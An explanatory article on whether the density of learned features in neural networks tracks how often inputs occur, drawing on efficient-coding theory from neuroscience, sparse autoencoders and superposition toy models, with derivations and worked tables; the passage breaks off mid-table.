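# Does the density of learned features in neural networks follow the input distribution, and can that guide interpretability?

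## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones. Walls, horizons and tree trunks supply many of these edges, and *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports the pattern in both natural and built scenes. A neural network trained to name the objects in photographs is therefore trained on some edge directions more often than others. Do more of its internal parts end up responding to the common directions? The same question applies to any property that varies in the training data, such as colours in images or names in text.

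An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the numbers in these operations using examples. Nobody specifies what the parts of the network should represent, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out after training. A large language model, which learns to predict text, may represent millions of distinct things. If how often something appears in the data reliably predicted how finely the network represents it, researchers would know in advance where to expect a lot of detail or very little.

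The expectation comes from efficient coding, an idea in neuroscience. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays along sensory nerves recode messages to cut redundancy while losing little information. Common inputs get outputs with few nerve impulses, and rare inputs get outputs with more. In Barlow's smallest example, a relay has two incoming and two outgoing fibres. The most common of the four input patterns produces no impulse in either outgoing fibre, and the rarest produces an impulse in both. Barlow's proposal was about saving impulses, and the claim that common stimuli should also get more cells came later. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, gave that claim an exact form, in which the number of cells tuned near a value is proportional to how often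 that value occurs.

### Inputs, units and features

The input distribution, p(s), is how often each value s of some property occurs in the data a system is exposed to. For edges, s is an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. To estimate p(s) for edges, Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, passed about 1.3 million training photographs through a bank of filters, each responding to edges near one angle, with the angles 5 degrees apart. They averaged the strength of each filter's response over the image, then divided by the total across angles to get each angle's share. For words, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, used a simple count, searching text for each name with a space on either side. This miscounts chemical elements like lead, whose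 name is also a common verb.

A unit is one artificial neuron in a network, and its response is a single number that varies with the input. Its tuning curve shows how that response changes with a property of the stimulus, such as its angle. Henderson and Serences measured tuning curves by giving an image network four sets of pictures, each with 48 pictures at each of 180 angles. They averaged each unit's response at each angle and fitted a bell-shaped curve. The centre of the curve is the angle that produces the strongest response, and its width shows how selective the unit is. A unit with a narrow curve centred on 90 degrees (horizontal, in their convention) in effect detects horizontal edges.

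Many units have no such simple description, so researchers talk about features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, in one unit or spread over many. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "mentions a dog" as an example. In the usual picture, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activations on a given input are the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

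Shi and colleagues use an example with two units to show why directions matter more than units. If each unit stores one feature and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back recovers the original features. The number of units that respond to each feature has risen from one to two, although the network represents the same features as before. A layer can also represent more features than it has units by using directions that overlap slightly (superposition), in which case counting units understates the number of features.

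### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When no single unit displays a feature, a researcher who already has a property in mind can use a probe, a simple model trained to predict that property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard version, a classifier that learns to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's representations. To probe for the angle of an edge, a researcher would record a layer's activations on thousands of images with known edge angles and fit a linear formula that predicts the angle from the activations.

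A successful probe shows that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that this does not show the network depends on that information. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can recover a broad range of properties even from networks with random, untrained weights. A poor score does not prove that the information is absent either, since a linear probe can miss what a nonlinear one would find.

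A sparse autoencoder needs no property named in advance. It is a separate model, trained to rebuild a network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder takes the vector of activations x and computes a strength for each entry i in the set:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength by that entry's direction v and adds everything up, along with a constant c:

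$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Training minimises the average of two terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|v_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared gap between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every nonzero strength and so keeps most strengths at zero on any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of v because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths on each input, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in a short primer in *Position*.

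The dictionary is the whole set of learned directions, and a latent is one entry in it. One latent that Templeton and colleagues found is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and images. Their three dictionaries had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any given token (a word or piece of a word). About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so a dictionary's total size can overstate how many of its latents are in use. The latents that were active at least once are called alive.

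Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call latents "features". Shi and colleagues distinguish the two because a latent is only a candidate, and researchers still have to establish whether it matches a feature of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a reason for this caution. If two features always occur together in the activations on which the autoencoder trains, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Suppose every horizontal edge in the autoencoder's training images were a horizon under a bright sky. A single latent for the combination would reconstruct the activations as well as two latents, even if the network represented edge and sky separately.

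### Four measures of density, and a case where they part

Feature density, d(s), is the number of neurons, units or latents per stretch of stimulus values. For example, if ten units have centres between 85 and 95 degrees, the density there is one per degree. Ganguli and Simoncelli use the same symbol for the density of cells in the brain.

Activation frequency is the share of inputs on which a latent is active, and papers on sparse autoencoders often call this density too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than a tenth of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses "feature density" for the same quantity and reports an average of about 0.0078. The design fixes this average, because the autoencoder keeps 32 of its 4,096 latents on each token, and 32 divided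 by 4,096 is about 0.0078. The average is therefore the same whatever the data contain, and only the spread around it can provide information about the inputs.

Sensitivity is how much a network's activations change for a small change in the stimulus. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, measure it by turning a striped pattern through a small angle and summing the squared changes across a layer. A close relative is Fisher information, which measures how precisely one could read the stimulus value from noisy responses. Henderson and Serences compute it from each unit's tuning curve r(s) and the variance of its responses v(s):

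$$J(s) = \sum_i \frac{r_i'(s)^2}{v_i(s)}$$

When every unit has independent noise of variance one, J(s) equals sensitivity. Both depend on the slope of each unit's tuning curve, which is zero at the peak. Even a large group of units with peaks at exactly 90 degrees therefore adds nothing to sensitivity at 90 degrees, but it does increase sensitivity at angles on either side.

A cruder measure is whether a concept has a latent at all. Templeton and colleagues tested this by giving the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five latents most active on the last token. A language model then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description centred on the concept or some part of it. A dictionary may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. They note that it might pick out New York City, for example, with one latent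 for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state.

A toy case shows how much these measures can differ. A layer has two units whose activations, for an edge at angle s, are cos 2s and sin 2s. As the edge turns through 180 degrees, the pair of activations travels once round a circle. In the data, 75 per cent of edges lie within 15 degrees of vertical or horizontal, which covers 60 of the 180 degrees, and the other 25 per cent lie in the remaining 120 degrees. Edges are spread evenly over the angles in each group. The common angles are therefore six times as frequent per degree as the oblique ones.

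Two hypothetical dictionaries for this layer each have 24 latents, and each latent is active on its own arc of the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates such arrangements with 4, 8 and 24 latents around a circle. The matched dictionary has 18 latents for the common angles and 6 for the oblique ones. In the even dictionary, every arc has the same width.

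| | Matched, common angles | Matched, oblique angles | Even, common angles | Even, oblique angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 18 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Width of each arc | 3.3° | 20° | 7.5° | 7.5° |
| Feature density (latents per 10°) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Activation frequency of each latent | 4.2% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Sensitivity of the layer (per squared radian) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
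| Does each angle have a latent with an arc under 10°? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the matched dictionary, feature density follows the data distribution exactly, and all features activate equally often. In the even dictionary, feature density does not depend on the data, and activation frequency varies sixfold. A reader who mistook a chart of activation frequencies for a chart of feature density would conclude that the even dictionary follows the data and the matched one does not.

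Sensitivity is 4 in every column because it is a property of the layer, and every column describes the same layer. It could change even if the number of units stayed the same, for instance if the activations moved faster around the circle near horizontal. As for the last row, a search of the matched dictionary would find no latent specific to edges at 50 degrees, although the two units determine that angle exactly.

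### Three questions in place of one

One question is whether the units and sensitivity of the trained network itself follow the input distribution, before anyone fits an autoencoder to the network. Researchers can test this directly by changing the network's training data and measuring whether its tuning changes to match.

A dictionary depends on the network and on the images or text that researchers run through it to train the autoencoder. In the toy case, one unchanging layer has two very different dictionaries. The two influences are hard to separate in practice. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a mixture of data very similar to the model's own training data, so when they compared their latents with the frequency of concepts in text, they could not say which dataset was responsible for the relationship.

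Would an answer to either question help anyone search a network? Barlow suggested in 1961 that frequency could guide an animal's search. A rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the cue to the correct turning among patterns of stimulation that also occur very roughly once a day. Whether frequency helps in a neural network depends largely on what the researcher wants to find. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks that begin with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks whose answer is a concept nobody has specified, such as what it is about certain headlines that predicts engagement. If the concept is known, a researcher can count how often it occurs and, given a dependable rule, estimate how large a dictionary would have to be to contain it. Researchers can't count a concept they haven't identified, so frequency could only suggest which parts of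 the data a dictionary is likely to cover thinly.

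## The formula for an optimal population of neurons

Suppose an animal has 100 cells for judging the angle of edges, and it sees far more horizontal edges than diagonal ones. If most cells respond to angles near horizontal, the animal can judge common angles precisely but rare ones poorly. *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2014) works out the best compromise for an animal with a limited number of cells and nerve impulses (spikes).

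### Building the population

Each of the N cells produces some number of spikes in a fixed time. The average number depends on the stimulus value s through the cell's tuning curve, h_n(s). The actual number varies around this average according to a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and each cell varies independently of the others. The Fisher information is then

$$I(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{h_n'(s)^2}{h_n(s)}$$

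Searching through every possible set of N curves is intractable, so Ganguli and Simoncelli consider only populations made by warping an even one. The even population has identical bell-shaped curves h(s − n), centred one unit apart, which overlap so that they add up to about 1 at every stimulus value. The warping squeezes the curves together in some places and spreads them out in others. If d(s) is the density of cells, the running total

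$$D(s) = \int_{-\infty}^{s} d(t)\,dt$$

counts the cells whose preferred values lie below s. The curve of cell n in the warped population is

$$h_n(s) = g(s_n)\, h(D(s) - n)$$

Here s_n is the cell's preferred value, and the gain g sets the height of the curve. Where d is large, D rises quickly, so the curves are close together and narrow. Tuning width is therefore proportional to 1/d(s), and each stimulus value still lies under about the same number of curves.

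Putting these curves into the expression for Fisher information gives

$$I(s) \approx c\, d(s)^2 g(s)$$

where c depends only on the shape of the original curve. The density appears squared because doubling it halves the width of each curve and so doubles its slope, and the information depends on the slope squared. Doubling the gain also doubles the slope, but it doubles the variance of the noise too, so the information only doubles.

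### Dividing up the cells and spikes

The population has N cells and an average of R spikes to spend:

$$\int d(s)\,ds = N, \qquad \int p(s)\,g(s)\,ds = R$$

The spike budget takes this simple form because the curves add up to 1 before the gain multiplies them, so the total firing for stimulus s is about g(s).

The goal is to maximise mutual information, the average amount that the responses reveal about the stimulus. This is very hard to compute for a large population, so Ganguli and Simoncelli maximise an expression based on Fisher information instead:

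$$H(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\int p(s)\,\log\frac{I(s)}{2\pi e}\,ds$$

H(s), the entropy of the stimulus, does not depend on the cells. What remains is the average logarithm of the accuracy, so the problem is to maximise

$$\int p(s)\,\log\!\left(d(s)^2 g(s)\right)ds$$

within the two budgets. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since going from 10 cells to 20 counts for as much as going from 50 to 100. It also turns the product into a sum, with one term for density and one for gain, and the two can be solved separately. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives one condition for each:

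$$\frac{2p(s)}{d(s)} = \lambda_1, \qquad \frac{p(s)}{g(s)} = \lambda_2\, p(s)$$

The left-hand side of the density condition is the benefit of adding a little more density at s. At the optimum this benefit is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving a cell from one value to another would help. Density must therefore be proportional to p(s), and since it has to add up to N, λ₁ is 2/N. In the gain condition, p(s) cancels. Extra spikes for a common stimulus are useful more often, but the animal also pays for them more often. The solution is

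$$d(s) = N\,p(s), \qquad g(s) = R$$

Tuning width is then proportional to 1/p(s). So is the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer could reliably detect:

$$\delta_{\min}(s) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(s)}} \propto \frac{1}{N\sqrt{R}\;p(s)}$$

If one value is twice as common as another, the optimal population has twice as many cells near it, with tuning curves half as wide, and the observer can detect differences half as large. When p(s) falls off as 1/s, the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to s. This relationship is Weber's law, which has long been known in human perception.

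Each cell in this population covers an equal share of the probability, 1/N, so all the cells fire equally often on average. The matched dictionary in the earlier example of edge angles had the same property. The spacing of the cells also encodes p(s). Ganguli and Simoncelli designed a decoder that uses this spacing to estimate the stimulus, without separate information about which values are common. In simulations where cells fired rarely, its error was within 1 per cent of the ideal decoder's with as few as 10 cells.

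### One hundred cells and two goals

Suppose 100 cells cover three equally wide ranges of stimulus values, which occur with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Maximising information assigns 60 cells to the first range, 30 to the second and 10 to the third. Tuning curves are twice as wide in the second range as in the first, and six times as wide in the third as in the first.

An animal might instead need to keep the average squared error of its estimates low, which means minimising the average of 1/I(s). Ganguli and Simoncelli show that the optimal density is then proportional to the square root of p(s), so the ranges get about 47, 33 and 19 cells. The gain is no longer constant, and cells that prefer rare stimuli respond more strongly.

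| | Common range (0.6) | Middle range (0.3) | Rare range (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum information** | | | |
| Cells | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Relative tuning width | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Relative gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative threshold | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Minimum squared error** | | | |
| Cells | 47 | 33 | 19 |
| Relative tuning width | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Relative gain | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Relative threshold | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

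By the same formulas, the average squared error of the population that maximises information is about 67 per cent higher than that of an even population with the same number of cells and spikes. Two thirds of that error comes from the rare range, although only a tenth of the stimuli fall there. The square-root population's error is 20 per cent lower than the even population's.

The square root also holds only if gain can vary between cells. If every cell must have the same gain, minimising squared error makes density proportional to the cube root of p(s), which gives about 43, 34 and 23 cells. Maximising information makes density proportional to p(s) whether or not gain can vary, because the density and gain terms separate. A sparse autoencoder also minimises squared error, but the error is in reconstructing activations, so its exponent must be derived separately.

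Both goals belong to a family that Ganguli and Simoncelli (2010), in *Implicit encoding of prior probabilities in optimal neural populations*, had solved earlier. A goal in this family depends on the average of I(s) raised to some power α below 1/3. If α is negative, the population should make this average as small as possible, and if α is positive, as large as possible. The best density is

$$d(s) \propto p(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\alpha - 1}{3\alpha - 1}$$

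The power a is the allocation exponent. Setting α to −1 gives the squared-error goal and an exponent of 1/2. As α approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1, the value that maximizes information. More negative values of α put more weight on the stimuli that the population represents worst, and the exponent falls towards 1/3. Positive values give exponents above 1, so common stimuli get more than their proportional share of cells.

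Every goal in the family therefore assigns more cells to more common stimuli. Finding that density rises with frequency, in a brain or a network, is weak evidence for any one goal. Researchers need to measure the exponent to tell the goals apart. Average firing rates cannot distinguish the goals, because they are equal across cells under all of them.

### A single neuron, and several dimensions at once

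A single neuron has a limited range of responses to divide among stimuli. Suppose its response rises steadily with the stimulus, with a small amount of noise that is the same at every response level. It transmits the most information if its response to s, as a fraction of its full range, equals the share of stimuli below s. This share is the cumulative distribution, P(s). With the three ranges above, the response would climb through 60 per cent of its range over the common stimuli, 30 per cent over the middle ones and 10 per cent over the rare ones. The neuron then uses all its response levels equally often, which is called histogram equalisation.

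Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, found nearly this arrangement in the fly's compound eye, where the responses of a class of interneurons approximately followed the cumulative distribution of contrast levels in natural scenes. In the population formula, when d(s) = N p(s), the warping function D(s) is N times the cumulative distribution P(s), so the population divides its cells among stimulus values as the fly's neuron divides its responses.

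A population can also consist of cells whose responses all rise with the stimulus, as they do with the loudness of a sound. A strong stimulus then makes nearly every cell fire, which uses many spikes. Ganguli and Simoncelli find that the density for maximum information is still N p(s), but the gain is proportional to 1/(1 − P(s)). Cells that start responding at low values are active for most stimuli, so they get a lower gain.

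Limits on activity can also make the optimal code depart from histogram equalisation. Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, studied codes in which some responses are penalised more than others and the code can change only which stimuli produce which responses. The optimal code then produces the more heavily penalised responses less often, and the Fisher information is no longer simply proportional to p(s)². They also found a way to identify what a code optimises. If a code maximises information without any limit on activity, and it adapts fully when the stimulus distribution changes, its distribution of responses should return to what it was before. If the code optimises something else, the distribution of responses should change.

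Real neurons usually respond to several properties at once, such as the angle of a pattern and the fineness of its stripes. Yerxa, Kee and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli*, extended the derivation to any number of dimensions. Density is still N p(s), where s is now a combination of values, and gain is still constant. However, density no longer determines each cell's position or the shape of its tuning. In two dimensions, for example, a population can double its density in a region by halving the width of the tuning curves along one dimension or by narrowing them less along both. Either change fits the density formula. Yerxa and colleagues had to compute suitable arrangements numerically, which they did for two dimensions.

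They then simulated an experiment that varied one property while holding the other fixed. For each of 500 random two-dimensional distributions, they sampled 25 cells and compared the sharpness of each cell's tuning with the probability of its preferred stimulus. The median correlation was 0.99. All the cells had the same true gain, but their gain appeared to vary because the fixed property was far from some cells' preferred values. An experimenter who measured only one of the properties that the cells represent could therefore wrongly reject the prediction of constant gain.

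### Tests on animals and people

In 2016, Ganguli and Simoncelli tested the formula on five properties, using published recordings of neurons in cats and macaque monkeys and published measurements of human discrimination thresholds. Two were properties of sounds, acoustic frequency and modulation frequency (how fast a sound's loudness rises and falls). The other three were visual properties, namely the orientation of edges, spatial frequency (the fineness of detail in an image) and speed. Ganguli and Simoncelli used 816 photographs and just under four hours of sound recordings to estimate how often different values of these properties occur.

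The table gives the share of the variation in tuning widths that each goal accounts for.

| Property | Cells recorded | Maximum information | Minimum squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic frequency | 553 auditory nerve fibres, cat | 39.6% | 32.0% |
| Modulation frequency | 262 midbrain neurons, cat | 69.1% | 55.8% |
| Orientation | 79 visual cortex cells, macaque | No width data | No width data |
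| Spatial frequency | 538 visual cortex cells, macaque | 47.7% | 36.0% |
| Speed | 76 cells in a motion area, macaque | 67.4% | 55.0% |

Much of the remaining variation is scatter between cells that no smooth curve could capture. The formula for maximum information accounted for 93.5 to 98.8 per cent as much variation as a power law with two additional free parameters, fitted directly to the widths. It also fitted better than the squared-error formula for all four properties. The measured gains support it too, because the squared-error goal requires higher gain for rare stimuli. In the data on spatial frequency and speed, gain varied a lot between cells but showed no systematic relationship with the preferred stimulus.

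The result for speed is less independent than the others. Measuring how often different speeds reach the eye is difficult, so Ganguli and Simoncelli inferred p(s) from human thresholds, then used it to predict the monkeys' cells. This tests whether thresholds and tuning widths are consistent with each other, but not whether either follows the environment.

The evidence is weaker for the number of cells, which is the part of the formula that concerns feature density. Ganguli and Simoncelli warn that their density estimates may be unrepresentative, because the samples are small and experimenters tend to find cells using stimuli from the middle of the usual range, which makes cells tuned to that part of the range more likely to enter the data. The densities were much closer to the formula than to an even spread, but for acoustic frequency, modulation frequency and spatial frequency they still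 differed from the formula by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The densities for speed did not (p = 0.15), although with only 76 cells the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The evidence for orientation is mixed. In the macaque data, more cells preferred horizontal and vertical edges, about as the formula predicts. A much larger set of 2,598 cells from the visual cortex of cats had the same two peaks, but they were considerably smaller than predicted. Tuning was narrower around horizontal but not around vertical. The results may differ because of the species or the part of the visual field that the cells cover. The macaque cells responded to the centre of gaze, and in the same study, cells for peripheral vision were spread almost evenly across orientations.

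Human thresholds matched the predictions closely, but they cannot show whether more cells are tuned to common stimuli. A threshold depends on d(s)²g(s), so a population with evenly spread cells and much higher gain for common stimuli could produce the same thresholds as one with more cells for those stimuli.

Ganguli and Simoncelli also tested the formula on filters learned by an algorithm, rather than on data from animals. They applied independent component analysis, which learns filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, to a million small patches of natural images. Of the 128 filters it learned, 98 had clear preferences for orientation and spatial frequency. The numbers and widths of these 98 filters agreed with the formula, though only qualitatively. This suggests that a learning procedure can arrive at roughly the predicted arrangement without having the formula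 built in.

### What the derivation assumes

1. **One continuous property.** Each cell responds to a single quantity, such as an angle. If several properties vary independently, the optimal population can combine a separate solution for each. Yerxa and colleagues handle properties that depend on each other, but only if they are continuous.

2. **A stable input distribution.** The values of s come from a distribution that does not change. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, suggest that tuning curves might adjust slowly to stable patterns in the environment while gains adjust quickly to temporary ones.

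3. **Tuning width tied to spacing.** All the curves are warped copies of one shape with a fixed overlap. Ganguli and Simoncelli call this perhaps their strongest assumption, since without it the problem has no unique solution. Yerxa and colleagues note that a different rule for how the curves cover the stimulus range makes gain rise with probability.

4. **Smooth changes.** Gain changes little across the width of one tuning curve. The approximation I(s) ≈ c d(s)²g(s) depends on this.

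5. **Poisson noise.** The variance of each cell's response equals its mean, and cells vary independently. The same density is still optimal if the variance is only proportional to the mean and neighbouring cells have correlated noise of a particular form.

6. **Fixed budgets.** The number of cells and the average number of spikes are both limited, and the cells have no other use.

7. **Information as the goal.** A stimulus matters only in proportion to how often it occurs. A rare predator gets few cells, however dangerous it is. Ganguli and Simoncelli consider this reasonable for early stages of sensory processing and unlikely for later stages that produce actions.

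8. **Fisher information as a stand-in for mutual information.** The substitution can fail with few cells, few spikes or tuning curves that are not smooth. Ganguli and Simoncelli treat the expression based on Fisher information as a lower bound on mutual information, but Wei and Stocker (2016), in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and Efficient coding*, show that it can be an upper bound when noise is small and is better regarded as an approximation. For the conditions in the 2016 tests, Ganguli and Simoncelli computed both quantities and found them within 1 per cent of each other.

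9. **A population that reaches the optimum.** The derivation identifies the best arrangement without explaining how cells would get there.

Ganguli and Simoncelli think it implausible that a brain optimises information directly. They conjecture that simpler rules could produce the same result. Each cell would adjust its tuning until its responses had the same mean and variance as every other cell's. The population would also have to cover the whole stimulus range, with only modest overlap between cells.

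## Where deep networks break the formula's assumptions

The rule d(s) = N p(s) describes noisy cells that share a supply of spikes and transmit the value of one stimulus. A trained network has no such noise or spikes, and it handles thousands of properties at once to do a task. Some of these differences leave the rule intact, but others replace proportionality with thresholds or make density depend as much on a feature's usefulness as on its frequency.

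### No noise and no spikes

A trained network normally produces the same activations every time it runs on the same photograph. Without noise, Fisher information is infinite wherever the activations change with the stimulus, and a single unit could encode an angle exactly. Shi and colleagues calculate that m units can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m messages if their outputs lie between −R and R and later layers can read each output to within δ. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, one unit distinguishes 201 values, and a smaller δ raises that number without limit. The absence of noise, taken alone, therefore removes the formula's basis for giving common values more units.

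Interference between features reintroduces something like noise. When two features have overlapping directions, activity in one slightly changes the reading of the other. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) approximate this interference as Gaussian noise in *Emergent phases of superposition*. The variance of this noise grows with the number of features active at once and shrinks as the layer gets wider. Unlike the noise in a nerve cell, interference depends on how the directions are arranged, so training can reduce it for some features while increasing it for others. In their model, more frequent features end up with less interference.

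Standard training also does not penalize activity. This alone would not change the density, because the terms for density and gain separate in the derivation. But training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) treats this penalty as a limit on the weights' total squared size. Unlike a spike budget, this limit counts a weight the same however often the network uses it. In the condition for gain, p(s) therefore no longer cancels, and using the limited weight on common inputs brings a larger benefit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a related finding by Pinto and colleagues (2024) that weight decay in language models disproportionately harms performance on rare tokens, a bias that the average training loss does not reveal.

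### Free response shapes and thousands of features

The formula ties the width of each tuning curve to the spacing between cells, but a network's weights can produce responses of many shapes, including ones that rise steadily with the stimulus. The earlier layer with activations cos 2s and sin 2s, for example, could become more sensitive near horizontal without gaining a unit there. When response shapes can vary freely, there is still reason for sensitivity to rise with how often a stimulus occurs, but the derivation no longer implies that the number of units rises too.

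In some layers, the choice of units is arbitrary, as in the earlier example of two rotated directions, so counting units means little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model, as an example. The choice is not arbitrary where each unit passes through its own nonlinear function, such as ReLU. This makes features more likely to line up with individual units, though they often don't.

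The formula also covers only one or a few continuous properties, whereas many features in a language model are simply present or absent. A feature such as "mentions a dog" has no neighbouring values to spread units over, and one direction is enough to represent it. Its frequency can then affect only whether it gets a direction and how much that direction overlaps with others. Superposition works for such features because most of them are absent from any given input.

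### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied this kind of storage in a small network whose true features they chose themselves. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

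Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss, and it represents how useful the feature would be in a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that classifies dog breeds.

Storing a feature reduces the error on that feature but can increase the error on others through interference. Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never reduces the total error, so the model keeps the m most important. With the ReLU, storing more can reduce it. If two features have opposite directions, activity in one pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU removes the error by setting that reading to zero. This fails only when both features are active, which is rare if they are sparse.

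In one demonstration, a model had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions and still ignored the fifth. At 90 per cent, it arranged all five in a pentagon. A model can therefore ignore a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or store it in overlap with others. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

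All the features in that demonstration were equally frequent. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, and then varied the frequency of one. When it became more frequent, the other directions moved away and left it more space. When it became rarer, it gradually lost space until it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Beyond that, the best arrangement dropped it completely. At that threshold, a proportional rule would still have given it 40 per cent as much space as each of the others.

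This threshold describes the best solution, which training does not always reach. Gradient descent did not move easily between the pentagon and the pairs, so the researchers trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

### When a rare feature beats a common one

The effect of usefulness is easiest to see with two features, A and B, that must share one dimension. Each is independently present (1) or absent (0). A is present in a fraction p_A of inputs and has importance I_A, and B has the corresponding values p_B and I_B. Shi and colleagues analyze the case where A and B are equally common and equally important, and their reasoning extends to unequal features.

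If the model stores only A and always reads B as absent, the average loss is I_B p_B. If it stores only B, the average loss is I_A p_A. If it stores both in opposite directions, they cancel when both are present, and the model reads both as absent. The average loss in this case is (I_A + I_B) p_A p_B.

| | A: 40% of inputs, importance 1. B: 10%, importance 20 | A: 40%, importance 1. B: 1%, importance 20 | A: 60%, importance 1. B: 10%, importance 1 |
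|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the model stores only A | 2.0 | 0.20 | **0.10** |
| Loss if the model stores only B | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Loss if the model stores both | 0.84 | **0.084** | 0.12 |

In the left-hand case, B occurs a quarter as often as A but gets the whole dimension, because errors on B count 20 times as much. Dividing the dimension in proportion to frequency would have given A 80 per cent of it.

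When B becomes another ten times rarer, the model can store both. A's frequency doesn't affect whether A is worth adding to a model that already stores B, because it multiplies both the benefit of storing A and the loss from collisions, and so cancels. Adding A is worthwhile if p_B is below I_A/(I_A + I_B), which is about 4.8 per cent here. A model can therefore leave out a common feature because a more important feature occurs too often for the two to be stored together.

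### Capacity goes where it lowers the loss most

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, extend this reasoning to any number of features. They define the capacity of feature i, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies, as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where w_i is the feature's direction. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair of equal length, and 0 for a feature that the model ignores. The capacities in a layer with D dimensions add up to at most D.

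At the optimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every partly stored feature. In the corresponding condition for cells, the benefit, 2p(s)/d(s), grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero, so every stimulus that occurs gets some share of the cells. In a network, the benefit of a feature's first small amount of capacity can be finite. If that benefit is smaller than the benefit of giving the capacity to other features, the feature gets none. A feature's capacity also cannot exceed 1, because a feature that already has its own dimension gains nothing from a second.

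Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few units. The weight v_i is the importance of feature i. The kurtosis k measures how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, and it rises as features become sparser. For k above 3, the best capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

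with any result below 0 set to 0 and any result above 1 set to 1. The constant λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D. If k is 3 or less, the D most important features get a dimension each and the rest get nothing.

The table applies this to five features that differ only in importance. A feature that is active 10 per cent of the time, with strengths spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 18.

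| Importance | Capacity: 2 dimensions, always active | Capacity: 2 dimensions, active 10% of the time | Capacity: 3 dimensions, active 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
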